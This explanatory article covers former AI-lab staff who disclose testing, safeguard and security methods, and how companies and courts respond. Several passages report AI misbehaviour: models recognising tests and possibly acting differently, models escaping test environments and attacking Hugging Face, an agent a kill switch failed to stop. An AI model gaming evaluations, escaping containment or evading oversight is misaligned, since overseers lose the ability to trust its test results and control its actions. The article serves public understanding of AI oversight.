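# Former insiders who disclose security-sensitive methods of AI developers, and the responses to disclosure

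## What is a security-sensitive method, and how does a former insider disclose one?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Former insiders sometimes publicly reveal how these companies build, test or guard their models. Since 2024, companies, courts and lawmakers have had to decide how to treat insiders who do this.

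A former insider is anyone who worked for a developer, as an employee or a contractor, and has since left or lost the job. A method of building, testing or guarding a model is security-sensitive if publishing the method could help an attacker, a rival company or a model under test. A model could benefit because models learn from published text, which can include descriptions of the tests.

According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for the staff of AI companies, California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers. These are developers that have trained, or begun to train, at least one model with 10^26 or more floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Those that also have large revenues face stricter duties. The law would not normally cover a firm that only builds products on someone else's model.

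### Five kinds of inside knowledge

Staff at AI developers have roughly five kinds of knowledge that outsiders mostly lack. The distinction matters because different people are likely to misuse each kind.

Model design and training covers the architecture (how the computations inside a model fit together), the training data, the computing power and the many small techniques that make training work. The most obvious misuser is a rival, who could skip months of failed experiments. Companies also seem to guard this information most closely. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, office space, company hardware and roughly the access that its own risk staff have. It still kept model architecture off limits, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story. Anthropic redacted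 most of the most informative evidence from the resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the ground that this evidence "could accelerate other AI developers".

The second kind is evaluation procedures, mostly dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something harmful, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Some are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions. In red-teaming, experts try to draw harmful output from the model, and in an uplift study, researchers measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. Disclosure can make a test less reliable even if no person misuses it. If the questions get into the model's training data, a later score may reflect memory instead of ability, which is called test contamination. Attackers can also learn from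 an evaluation, because a good one starts from a threat model, a detailed account of how somebody would cause the harm.

Safeguards are also security-sensitive. They include the training that makes a model refuse, the filters that screen requests, and the monitors that track what a model does when it acts on its own. An attacker who knows how a filter works can evade it more easily, and in principle so could a model that had read about its own monitor.

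Company security includes controlling who can copy a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, and detecting theft by criminals, foreign governments or competitors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists the names of employees with access to internal models, and the details of audits, among the things better kept from the public. It also acknowledges that developers may be reluctant to disclose practices that show their internal processes to be inadequate. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a developer is withholding information to protect security or to hide inadequate processes.

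Finally, unreleased capability results are findings about what a model can do, obtained before its public release. If they are disclosed, a rival learns that a goal is achievable, which is useful even without the method, and an attacker learns where to look.

The kinds overlap in practice. In September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it stronger but left less of its reasoning visible. This claim concerned both design and safeguards, because overseers read that reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

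### How much a disclosure gives away

The harm a disclosure could do depends on how detailed it is, as well as on the kind of information. A disclosure can stop at any of four levels of detail: that a method exists, what it found, how it works, and the material itself.

A developer might run a biology test on each new model to find out whether it could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. If a former employee discloses only that the test exists, outsiders can ask for the result. Disclosing that the model passed tells them it showed the dangerous ability. Explaining how to run the test lets other scientists judge whether the result means anything, but it also lets a careless developer train its next model to get a reassuring score. Publishing the questions lets anyone repeat the test, but may ruin it for later models.

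No industry standard uses exactly these levels, but *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, comes close. It sorts the contents of a biology evaluation by who should see them: the public, a trusted network (government agencies, selected researchers, other developers), or only the few parties responsible for managing the risk. The tiers apply to the running example roughly as follows.

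| Level of detail | The biology test | Who should see it, on the Forum's tiers |
|---|---|---|
| That a thing exists | "The test exists" | The public |
| What it found | "The model passed it" | The public in outline; trusted networks for the detailed analysis |
| How it works | "This is how to run it" | The public in outline; trusted networks for the full method |
| The material itself | "Here are the questions" | Developers, evaluators and security agencies, apart from harmless samples |

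At the second level, how much to disclose depends on the result. If an evaluation finds a weakness in a particular model that could seriously raise biological risk, the Forum would withhold even the model's name. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little beyond an overall risk rating. Some experts want more detail published when the claim is that a model *cannot* do something, because outsiders need the detail to check the claim and less of it could be misused.

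The fourth level has exceptions as well. The Forum asks for each benchmark report to include one sample question, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed, and for public benchmarks to be reported in full. Information about a specific weakness can be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period. The Forum suggests 12 months as an example.

These are the companies' preliminary views, and they serve commercial interests as well as safety. The Forum gives "proprietary concerns" as one reason for keeping training data private. Many of its experts wanted developers to publish the techniques they use to bring out a model's full ability during a test, but the Forum found too little consensus and left those techniques to be shared within trusted networks. Other researchers favor more openness. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark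 evaluations?* (2025) argues that a wider pool of reviewers would catch mistakes, because the science of evaluation is young and testers sometimes work under severe time pressure.

The amount of detail in a disclosure is a poor measure of harm on its own. A rival may get most of what it needs about a model design just by learning that the approach works, while the full text of a test that nobody uses any more could be harmless.

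### Seven people to tell

A person can disclose information to a manager, the board, a regulator, a legislator, an outside evaluator, a journalist or the public at large. Advocates often use broader categories. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* has three: the employer, a government body, and the public, which usually means the press. The longer list is useful because the company has less control over the information further down the list, though the decline is uneven.

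If someone reports a concern to a manager, the company keeps full control over what happens next, and it can choose to do nothing. Some companies promise to protect employees who report internally. Microsoft's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), offers employees anonymity and protection from retaliation if they raise concerns through the company's existing channels. Reporting to the board also keeps the concern inside the company, but the board has authority over the managers, which helps when the managers are the problem.

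A regulator is the first recipient whom the company cannot instruct, but officials can usually keep a secret. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* relies on this in proposing that the public receive summaries while regulators and trusted third parties receive sensitive detail through secure channels. Legislators are less likely to keep a secret, because they can question a company in an open hearing and have political reasons to do so.

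An outside evaluator is an independent body, such as METR, that a developer lets examine its models or incidents. It fits less easily on the list than a legislator does, because a contract can give the developer more control over it. NDTV reported that Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the upper two do not, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which they may challenge in public.

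Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms from OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models deceive their developers. Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. An employee who tells an approved evaluator something alarming therefore has no assurance that the public will hear it.

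If an employee instead talks to the same evaluator outside the approved arrangement, the company has little control over the information, and the employee may have broken a rule without realizing it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warned that staff with confidentiality agreements may worry about breaching them even when they speak to reviewers the company has invited. It recommended that management spell out what employees may share. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) acknowledged that there were still no standards for what evaluators working inside a company should see or how they should report it.

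When a former insider gives material to a journalist, the newspaper decides what to print. The company can comment, deny the claims or ask the newspaper to leave details out. Once the material is public, nobody can recall it, and copies may end up in the training data of the next model.

Most insiders seem to start with internal channels. In the six cases published by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, insiders usually raised a concern internally and went outside when that failed. Six cases is a small sample, and a concern that a manager quietly fixes is unlikely to become a published case, so the pattern is weak evidence of how often internal reporting works. It does fit what staff have asked for. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* quotes a passage in which current and former employees wanted an anonymous route to the board, to regulators and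 to "an appropriate independent organization".

### Warnings, stolen secrets and unknown sources

The list leaves out one possible recipient, a competitor. Someone who takes a training recipe to a new employer may breach the same confidentiality agreement as someone who tells a reporter about a failed safety test, but their purposes are nearly opposite. The recipe is valuable to the new employer only while nobody else knows it, and it is worth little without the working detail. A warning needs to reach a wide audience, and the first or second level of detail is often enough.

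The effects are harder to separate than the purposes, because rivals can also read what newspapers publish. Companies worry about leaks to rivals even through authorised channels. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic withholds its architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other developers. A person familiar with the negotiations over evaluators' access told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also bear on how risky its model is. The same fact can therefore be both a trade secret (roughly, information that is valuable because its owner keeps it from general knowledge) and evidence of danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats a clear reporting process as a way to serve accountability while protecting secrets and security.

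It also matters whether the person still works for the developer. Current employees have fresh information and access to internal channels, but they can lose their jobs. Former employees don't face that risk, but their knowledge becomes outdated, and their old contracts may still bind them. The two groups sometimes speak out together, as in June 2024, when thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the signatories' objection that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

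A person can voice a concern without disclosing a method. In September 2026 Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and happy to be allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. His post expressed an opinion and disclosed nothing on the four-level scale.

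A leak is the release of non-public information without the owner's permission, typically through a reporter who does not name the source. Readers of an anonymous leak cannot tell whether it came from a current or former employee, a contractor, an evaluator or a hacker, or whether the source meant to warn the public or hurt the company. They guess, usually from who seems to benefit and what happens next.

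The aftermath of the Astra story shows how unreliable such guesses are. OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak and, around the start of October, dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, but nobody has publicly established the source. In its statement of October 9, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI says that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The statement does not mention the article. OpenAI also denies that it dismissed them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute the charge, and in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* they deny that they were the source and write that they do not know who was. An outside researcher whom OpenAI's investigators reportedly suspected also denies it, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats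 that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article.

The three were current employees during the conduct in dispute and former insiders when they published their letter. They addressed it to OpenAI's oversight committees and then posted it online, so it went to both the board and the public. An anonymous source can also leave a company between talking to a reporter and the story's publication, without readers knowing.

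Whether a source counts as a whistleblower matters legally as well as rhetorically. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that companies sometimes dispute whether a source is a whistleblower or merely a disgruntled employee. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that whistleblower laws aim to protect people who disclose wrongdoing "through the proper channels". To apply such a law, a court has to know who spoke, to whom and about what, and an anonymous leak usually leaves at least the speaker's identity unknown.

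## What have former staff revealed about how models are tested?

Several former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have spoken under their own names about how models are tested. Readers can therefore judge what each was in a position to know and compare each claim with the developer's answer.

Before a release, a developer typically chooses a version of the model, tests it for dangerous capabilities, writes up the results in a safety report, and has an internal body decide whether the launch can go ahead. Former staff have raised doubts about most of these steps. Daniel Kokotajlo's account concerns the launch decision, and Steven Adler's account concerns the choice of version. Jacob Coxon talked about how models behave during tests, and David Robinson about what happens when a company relies on finding faults after launch. Benjamin De Kraker lost his job at xAI over a post in which he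 said almost nothing about testing.

### Daniel Kokotajlo: a trial without approval

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022 as a governance researcher and asked him to forecast AI progress. He resigned in April 2024, prepared to forfeit his equity rather than sign away his right to criticise the company, and helped organise the "Right to Warn" letter that June. He also described one episode to Kevin Roose of the New York Times, and JL (2024) reposted the updated version of Roose's article on a blog.

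OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" to review new models for major risks before public release. Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its search engine, Bing, in India. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained the then unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft went ahead without the board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the trial from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling it out more widely.

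This is a disclosure at the first level of detail. Kokotajlo revealed that a trial had taken place without a review, but he gave no test results and did not explain how the board assessed a model. He also knew of the missing approval only second-hand. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was critical, and called the India story his only specific complaint in an article otherwise about culture and secrecy.

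Platformer published its account while Microsoft was still denying the story. The first version of Roose's article, which NZ Herald carried, has only the denial. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw said that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it.

Microsoft reversed itself after the article appeared. Shaw said in a second statement that Bing had run "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4. (A flight is a trial of a new feature on some of a product's users.) He confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, and said it approved them later.

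Some evidence had been public for more than a year. Fortune (2023) reported that a user in India named Gupta encountered a hostile Bing chatbot months before the product's launch, and that it called his idea of sharing screenshots a "futile and desperate attempt". Futurism found that testers in India had been describing similar problems on Microsoft's question forum by late November 2022, over two months before the chatbot's Western launch. These reports established that an early chatbot had reached Indian users, but only an insider or Microsoft could establish which model it ran on and whether anybody had approved it, which were the points Microsoft disputed.

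Kokotajlo said that the board did nothing to stop the wider rollout, while Microsoft said in its second statement that the board gave its approval afterwards. Both accounts can be true. The late approval may have followed a serious review or been a formality, and Shaw's statement doesn't show which. In either case, the review came too late to protect the people who had already used the model.

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems", and pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff. Roose does not quote her on India.

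Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises a 2025 article in The Atlantic, which reported that OpenAI's board had found that its chief executive, Sam Altman, "had not been forthcoming" on several matters, including a breach of the safety board's protocols. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* describes a 2026 New Yorker investigation. According to Madhyamam, OpenAI had advised against the India trial, and board member Tasha McCauley heard of it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the 2024 letter, said that the incident had been "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam also dates Microsoft's confirmation to after the New Yorker investigation, which must be wrong, since the confirmation already appears in the 2024 text that JL reposted.

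### Steven Adler: which version of the model gets tested

Adler led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, according to Frazier and Adler's introduction to a podcast on the website Lawfare. After leaving, he asked whether OpenAI was testing the versions of its models that it had promised to test. His argument depends on a point about fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one task.

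The public version of a model is a poor guide to the worst that the model could do. Its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score on a biology test may reflect refusals as well as a lack of knowledge. It also has not been trained specifically for the dangerous task. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals and provide that training. Suppose a company treats a model as dangerous if it scores 60 out of 100, and the public version scores 40. A fine-tuned version that no longer refuses and has practised on related problems might score 65. The company would classify the same underlying model as safe or dangerous depending on which version it tested.

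The higher score matters if somebody else could produce the fine-tuned version. A thief who copied the model's weights could, and so could anyone if the developer published them. The test also gives the developer some warning of what its next model may do without special training.

In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Adler wrote that only OpenAI had committed to testing such task-specific versions. He called its vision "truly laudable" but could not tell from its published reports whether it was keeping the commitment. Outsource Accelerator reports that he told the Financial Times in April 2025 that it was "great" that OpenAI had set such a high bar. It also reports his warning that the company might be underestimating the worst risks if it skipped these tests on its most advanced models.

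Adler wrote about how OpenAI tests its models but disclosed no method. He compared a public promise with public reports and found a gap, so his writing belongs at the first level of detail. He knew from his years at the company where to look and why the gap mattered, but a patient outsider could have made the same comparison.

The Financial Times's own reporting supported him. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the newspaper found that OpenAI had run the specialised tests only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini, a model released in early 2025, mentioned that a fine-tuned GPT-4o had succeeded at a biological task but gave no fine-tuned result for any newer model. Commenting on Adler's post, Kokotajlo recalled telling colleagues in 2022, when his team began planning such evaluations, that the tests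 would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of them. He wrote that his colleagues had agreed and said they would get there in time.

A related complaint concerned checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. A former technical employee, whom The Decoder does not name, called it bad practice to test a checkpoint and then release a later version. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Whether testing a checkpoint is enough depends on what changed before release, and outsiders have no way to compare the two versions.

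OpenAI replied that no standard required fine-tuning, and that the company followed best practices and documented them openly. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said that OpenAI had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, with automation making up for some of the lost time. Adler had asked about OpenAI's own commitment rather than an industry standard. In The Decoder's account, OpenAI did not name a recent model in its reply that it had fine-tuned and tested.

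There are also reasonable doubts about how much these tests can show, and they are expensive because they need custom data and outside experts. One reader of Adler's post objected that the most capable version of a model does not yet exist when the model is released, because outsiders will keep improving the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. The person who replied largely agreed, but pointed out that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in house and do not seem to test even those. Adler wrote that "people can totally disagree" about whether testing fine-tuned models is necessary.

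Within days of the Financial Times report, OpenAI changed the commitment. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles severe risks, is dated April 15. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported Adler's criticism that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. He accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he also said he was glad overall to see the framework updated. According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, he thought it better for OpenAI to drop a commitment than to keep it and not follow it, but he wanted the company to be clearer that it had done so. Asked about its testing policies, an OpenAI spokesperson referred CyberScoop to passages of the new framework. A rewrite of this size probably did not begin with one critical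 article, so the timing is weak evidence that Adler caused it.

Later in 2025, OpenAI ran the kind of test Adler had asked for. It fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it was releasing publicly, to cause harm, to see whether the model could reach the framework's "High" danger threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. METR (2025) reviewed the method at OpenAI's invitation and made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI would consider only changes that were relevant to catastrophic risk, improved the tests, and could be put into practice within 14 working days.

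The case for fine-tuning is clearest with a model like this one, because any user can retrain it. The test shows that OpenAI was able and willing to do the work for an openly published model, but it does not answer Adler's question about the closed models that OpenAI released earlier.

### How much time the testers had

According to the same Financial Times report, OpenAI had also cut the time for safety tests. Testers had six months for GPT-4 and only days for o3, according to The Decoder. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) likewise reported a fall from months to days. The Financial Times did not name its sources, who were involved in the testing, so it is unclear how many of them had left the company. OpenAI said that it had made testing more efficient but still evaluated its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

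A shorter testing period may not weaken automated tests, because a computer can run thousands of questions overnight. It does more harm to work that depends on people, such as an expert spending weeks looking for a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test. The number of days alone is not enough to determine which kind of testing OpenAI had cut.

In an earlier dispute over the hurried testing of GPT-4o in 2024, an OpenAI representative answered in much more detail. According to his account in the Sun Journal, he foresaw that time would be tight and agreed with company leaders in April that if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for some weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory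 Group, which receives a scorecard of risks and advises the company's leaders.

That outlines how a test was organised, which puts it at the third level of detail. It came from the company's side, in defence of its conduct. A developer can release procedural detail when it helps its case, but a former employee who did the same might be breaking a contract.

### Jacob Coxon: models that recognise a test

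Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, lists his time at the company as three years in its headline, but its text shows that he split those years between Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he spent only four months at Anthropic and left before any of his equity there vested.

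In his resignation posts on X, he accused the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The next day, in the interview with Mills for Axios, he said that models that know they are being tested had once been science fiction but were now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He added that the models think about being tested.

If he is right, some test results are less reliable than they seem. An evaluation is useful because it predicts what a model will do in real use, but a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well during the test and differently afterwards. The problem is worst for tests of conduct, such as whether a model will deceive its user. It can also affect tests of ability, if a model has some reason to hide what it can do.

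However, a model might notice that a scenario looks artificial and still act as it would have otherwise. To find out whether suspicion changes the result, researchers would have to compare the model's behaviour when it does and does not suspect a test, and Coxon offered no such comparison.

His remark was a second-level disclosure because it described something that staff had observed about models. He did not name a model or evaluation, say how often this happens, or describe the clues that reveal a test. Listing those clues would have been a third-level disclosure, which could help evaluators build more realistic tests but could also help later models detect tests.

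Coxon's remark is supported by his own experience and by the fact that colleagues could easily contradict it. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with his resignation post, though that post was about the race between companies and the danger of the technology. He also pointed to the summer's cyber incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. Both companies had announced these incidents themselves. The incidents are evidence that developers have had trouble containing models during tests, which is a separate problem from models recognising that they are being tested.

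Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and he did not report any test that it had skipped or result that it had hidden. He feared for the future, predicting that competition would wear down oversight: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". This qualification is easy to miss beside posts that describe companies as gambling with people's lives.

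Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered the Associated Press's request for comment. Anthropic had said shortly before that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who agreed with his concerns, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. The public reacted mostly to the warning about extinction and far less to the remark about tests.

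### David Robinson: finding the faults after launch

Robinson knew about OpenAI's testing through his work as its safety transparency lead, a position reported in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. *'Time for trial and error is over'*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, reports that he said he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches in his three and a half years at the company. After resigning, he published an essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026.

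The essay is about what OpenAI calls iterative deployment. The company releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens its safeguards in response, so public use is in effect the last stage of testing. Robinson acknowledged that OpenAI had thrived this way. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He argued that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers add redundancy so that a single fault or human error does not cause a disaster.

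An advocate of gradual release could answer that laboratory tests miss problems that only millions of users will find, and that it is better to find them while models are still fairly weak. Robinson argued that this trade-off gets worse over time. Gradual release works as long as each failure is small enough to recover from, and he doubted that this would remain true.

Robinson cited as evidence the July 2026 attack by an OpenAI model on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a more recent case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. He did not need to reveal anything secret to make the argument. His description of the company's approach is at the first level of detail, and the failures he listed are at the second at most. The press accounts of the essay mention no unpublished evaluation results and do not describe how OpenAI runs its tests, although Robinson oversaw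 12 safety reports and presumably knew a good deal about both.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Statements by OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer partly support this, as both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards. But those pauses came after the models had broken out, which is the sequence Robinson was complaining about.

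According to Tom's Hardware, he had considered staying to argue for change from within but concluded that the pace of work made this next to impossible. He resigned shortly after reports that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and his two colleagues. Bot Mutiny, summarising a TechCrunch report, notes that TechCrunch described no connection between the resignation and the dismissals.

### Benjamin De Kraker: ranking an unreleased model

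De Kraker worked on xAI's human data team. On February 8, 2025, he posted his personal ranking of AI models for writing code. He put several OpenAI models at the top and xAI's then-unreleased Grok 3 just below them, with the note "expected, tbd". Four days later he announced that he had resigned.

Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird" that an xAI engineer was forced to resign* (2025) includes the engineer's account. He said xAI had told him to delete the post or lose his job because he had acknowledged that Grok 3 existed. He refused, calling the post "very clearly a harmless personal opinion" and pointing out that xAI and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had already discussed the model publicly. According to Futurism, Musk had announced it on the same platform more than a month earlier.

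xAI's side of the dispute comes only from De Kraker. He reported that the company's formal demand treated even the words "Grok 3 – TBD" as confidential information. Windows Central quotes no statement from xAI itself. Musk replied to the resignation post with "That's weird", which neither confirmed the demand nor defended it.

If De Kraker's account is complete, he went no further than the first level of detail, disclosing only the existence of Grok 3, which was already public. He wrote that he did not know how well Grok 3 would do. Still, a company could reasonably worry about such a post, because readers may take an employee's guess about an unreleased model as a hint from someone who has seen the scores. This hint was unflattering, since he expected Grok 3 to rank below OpenAI's models. De Kraker suspected that the low ranking was the real objection, but he had no proof.

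He also seems to have had a clear idea of what was confidential. He mentioned that he had been working on a "very cool" feature but declined to describe it, because doing so would reveal actual confidential information.

### Criticism without a method

Other departing staff have criticised how companies weigh safety without describing a particular test. Jan Leike, who had led an OpenAI team on the risks of powerful models, wrote on leaving in May 2024 that safety culture had "taken a back seat to shiny products". William Saunders, a former research engineer there, said the next month that he had not signed up to put things into the world "and see what happens and fix them afterward", a complaint close to the one Robinson made two years later. Neither Leike nor Saunders disclosed anything an attacker or a rival could use.

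None of the five cases in this section went beyond the second level of detail. Kokotajlo, Adler and De Kraker stayed at the first level. Coxon reached the second, and Robinson reached it at most, by describing failures that others had already revealed.

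## What have former staff revealed about weak security at AI companies?

Two former OpenAI researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and William Saunders, also warned publicly in 2024 that AI companies guard their models and research poorly. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had e-mailed executives about weak security during model tests, months before the company's agents escaped from their test environments and attacked Hugging Face.

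A security warning differs from other disclosures because an attacker may be able to use it at once. A thief could exploit a gap in access controls the day it is disclosed, but could do nothing with Adler's complaint about fine-tuning. The danger mostly ends when the company fixes the gap, whereas a published set of test questions stays public.

For a security flaw, the four levels of detail are roughly that a weakness exists, what it exposes, how to get through it, and the means to do it, such as a working program or a password. The first level is close to harmless for most methods, but for a flaw it may help an attacker choose a target. A foreign intelligence service, though, probably already knows that OpenAI is worth attacking. The second level reveals more because it also indicates what a break-in would yield.

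A company that wants to rebut a warning has a similar problem, because a convincing answer would describe its defences. The public therefore tends to get a short accusation and a short denial, with too little detail to check either.

*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) records the Senate hearing at which Saunders spoke. Another witness, the former Google researcher Margaret Mitchell, mentioned techniques for checking whether training data contains illegal images. She would not describe them in public "because of potential malicious actors watching", but offered to follow up privately.

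### Leopold Aschenbrenner: a memo and a planning document

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, reportedly for leaking. He gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Transformer summarises in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He described a security memo that reached the board and a planning document that he sent to people outside the company.

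Aschenbrenner wrote a memo in 2023 titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", three people familiar with the matter told Reuters. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a November 2026 Reuters story carried by NDTV, reports that the memo described his fear that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, according to the same people. Aschenbrenner said he thought OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, who mostly told him it was helpful.

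By his account, OpenAI suffered a major security incident a few weeks later, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board then apparently "hassled leadership about security". He said OpenAI's leaders made it clear they were very unhappy with him for going to the board, and that human resources gave him an official warning.

The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times story, connects his remarks on the podcast to a breach that OpenAI had never announced. In early 2023 a hacker stole discussions from an employee forum but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI*. Reuters reported that the hacker took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had seen only message channels open to the whole company. It did not tell the public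 or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information and posed no threat to national security.

For more than a year, hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have known that a break-in had followed the memo. The theft shows that an outsider got in, but it doesn't prove Aschenbrenner's larger claim, which was about weights and algorithms.

He called the planning document a "brainstorming document" about the preparedness, safety and security measures needed on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. "I shared that with three external researchers for feedback. That's the leak," he said, NDTV reported in 2024. He maintained that such sharing was normal at OpenAI at the time and that he had removed the sensitive information.

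By his account, OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He answered that the company had already published a similar timeline. If that was its only objection, the line could embarrass OpenAI or interest a rival, but it would not help anyone break in. Outsiders can't judge whether the rest of the document was equally harmless without reading it, and a paper on future security measures could easily contain details that would help an attacker.

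OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment. More than a week after the interview, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI #8* that OpenAI had still not responded, and reminded readers that they had only one side of the story. In July an OpenAI spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised but that "this did not lead to his separation".

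The two sides contradict each other about the memo. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him explicitly that the memo was why he got "a firing and not a warning" for sharing the other document. Bourgeois's statement seems to rule out that the memo contributed to the dismissal at all, so the accounts conflict even if OpenAI saw the outside sharing as the offence and the earlier warning only as an aggravating factor.

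Aschenbrenner also suspected a political motive. He said that before his dismissal a lawyer asked him about his views on AGI and government involvement, his team's loyalty, and what he had been doing when the board briefly removed Sam Altman in 2023. He was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter calling for Altman's return. If his account is accurate, the company seems to have had wider doubts about him, but the questions don't show which doubt was decisive.

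Two months after losing his job, he published a widely read essay on the future of AI, and he later built a hedge fund based on its thesis, according to Fortune (2025).

### William Saunders: who could have taken GPT-4

William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years before resigning in February 2024. On September 17, 2024, he testified under oath to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he describes "long periods of time" when weaknesses would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Hendrix's transcript of the spoken version has "employees" instead of "engineers", which may be a wider group.

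He said that someone could steal a model but did not say that anyone had. The risk was still serious, because a thief could run the model without the company's filters and fine-tune it to remove its refusals.

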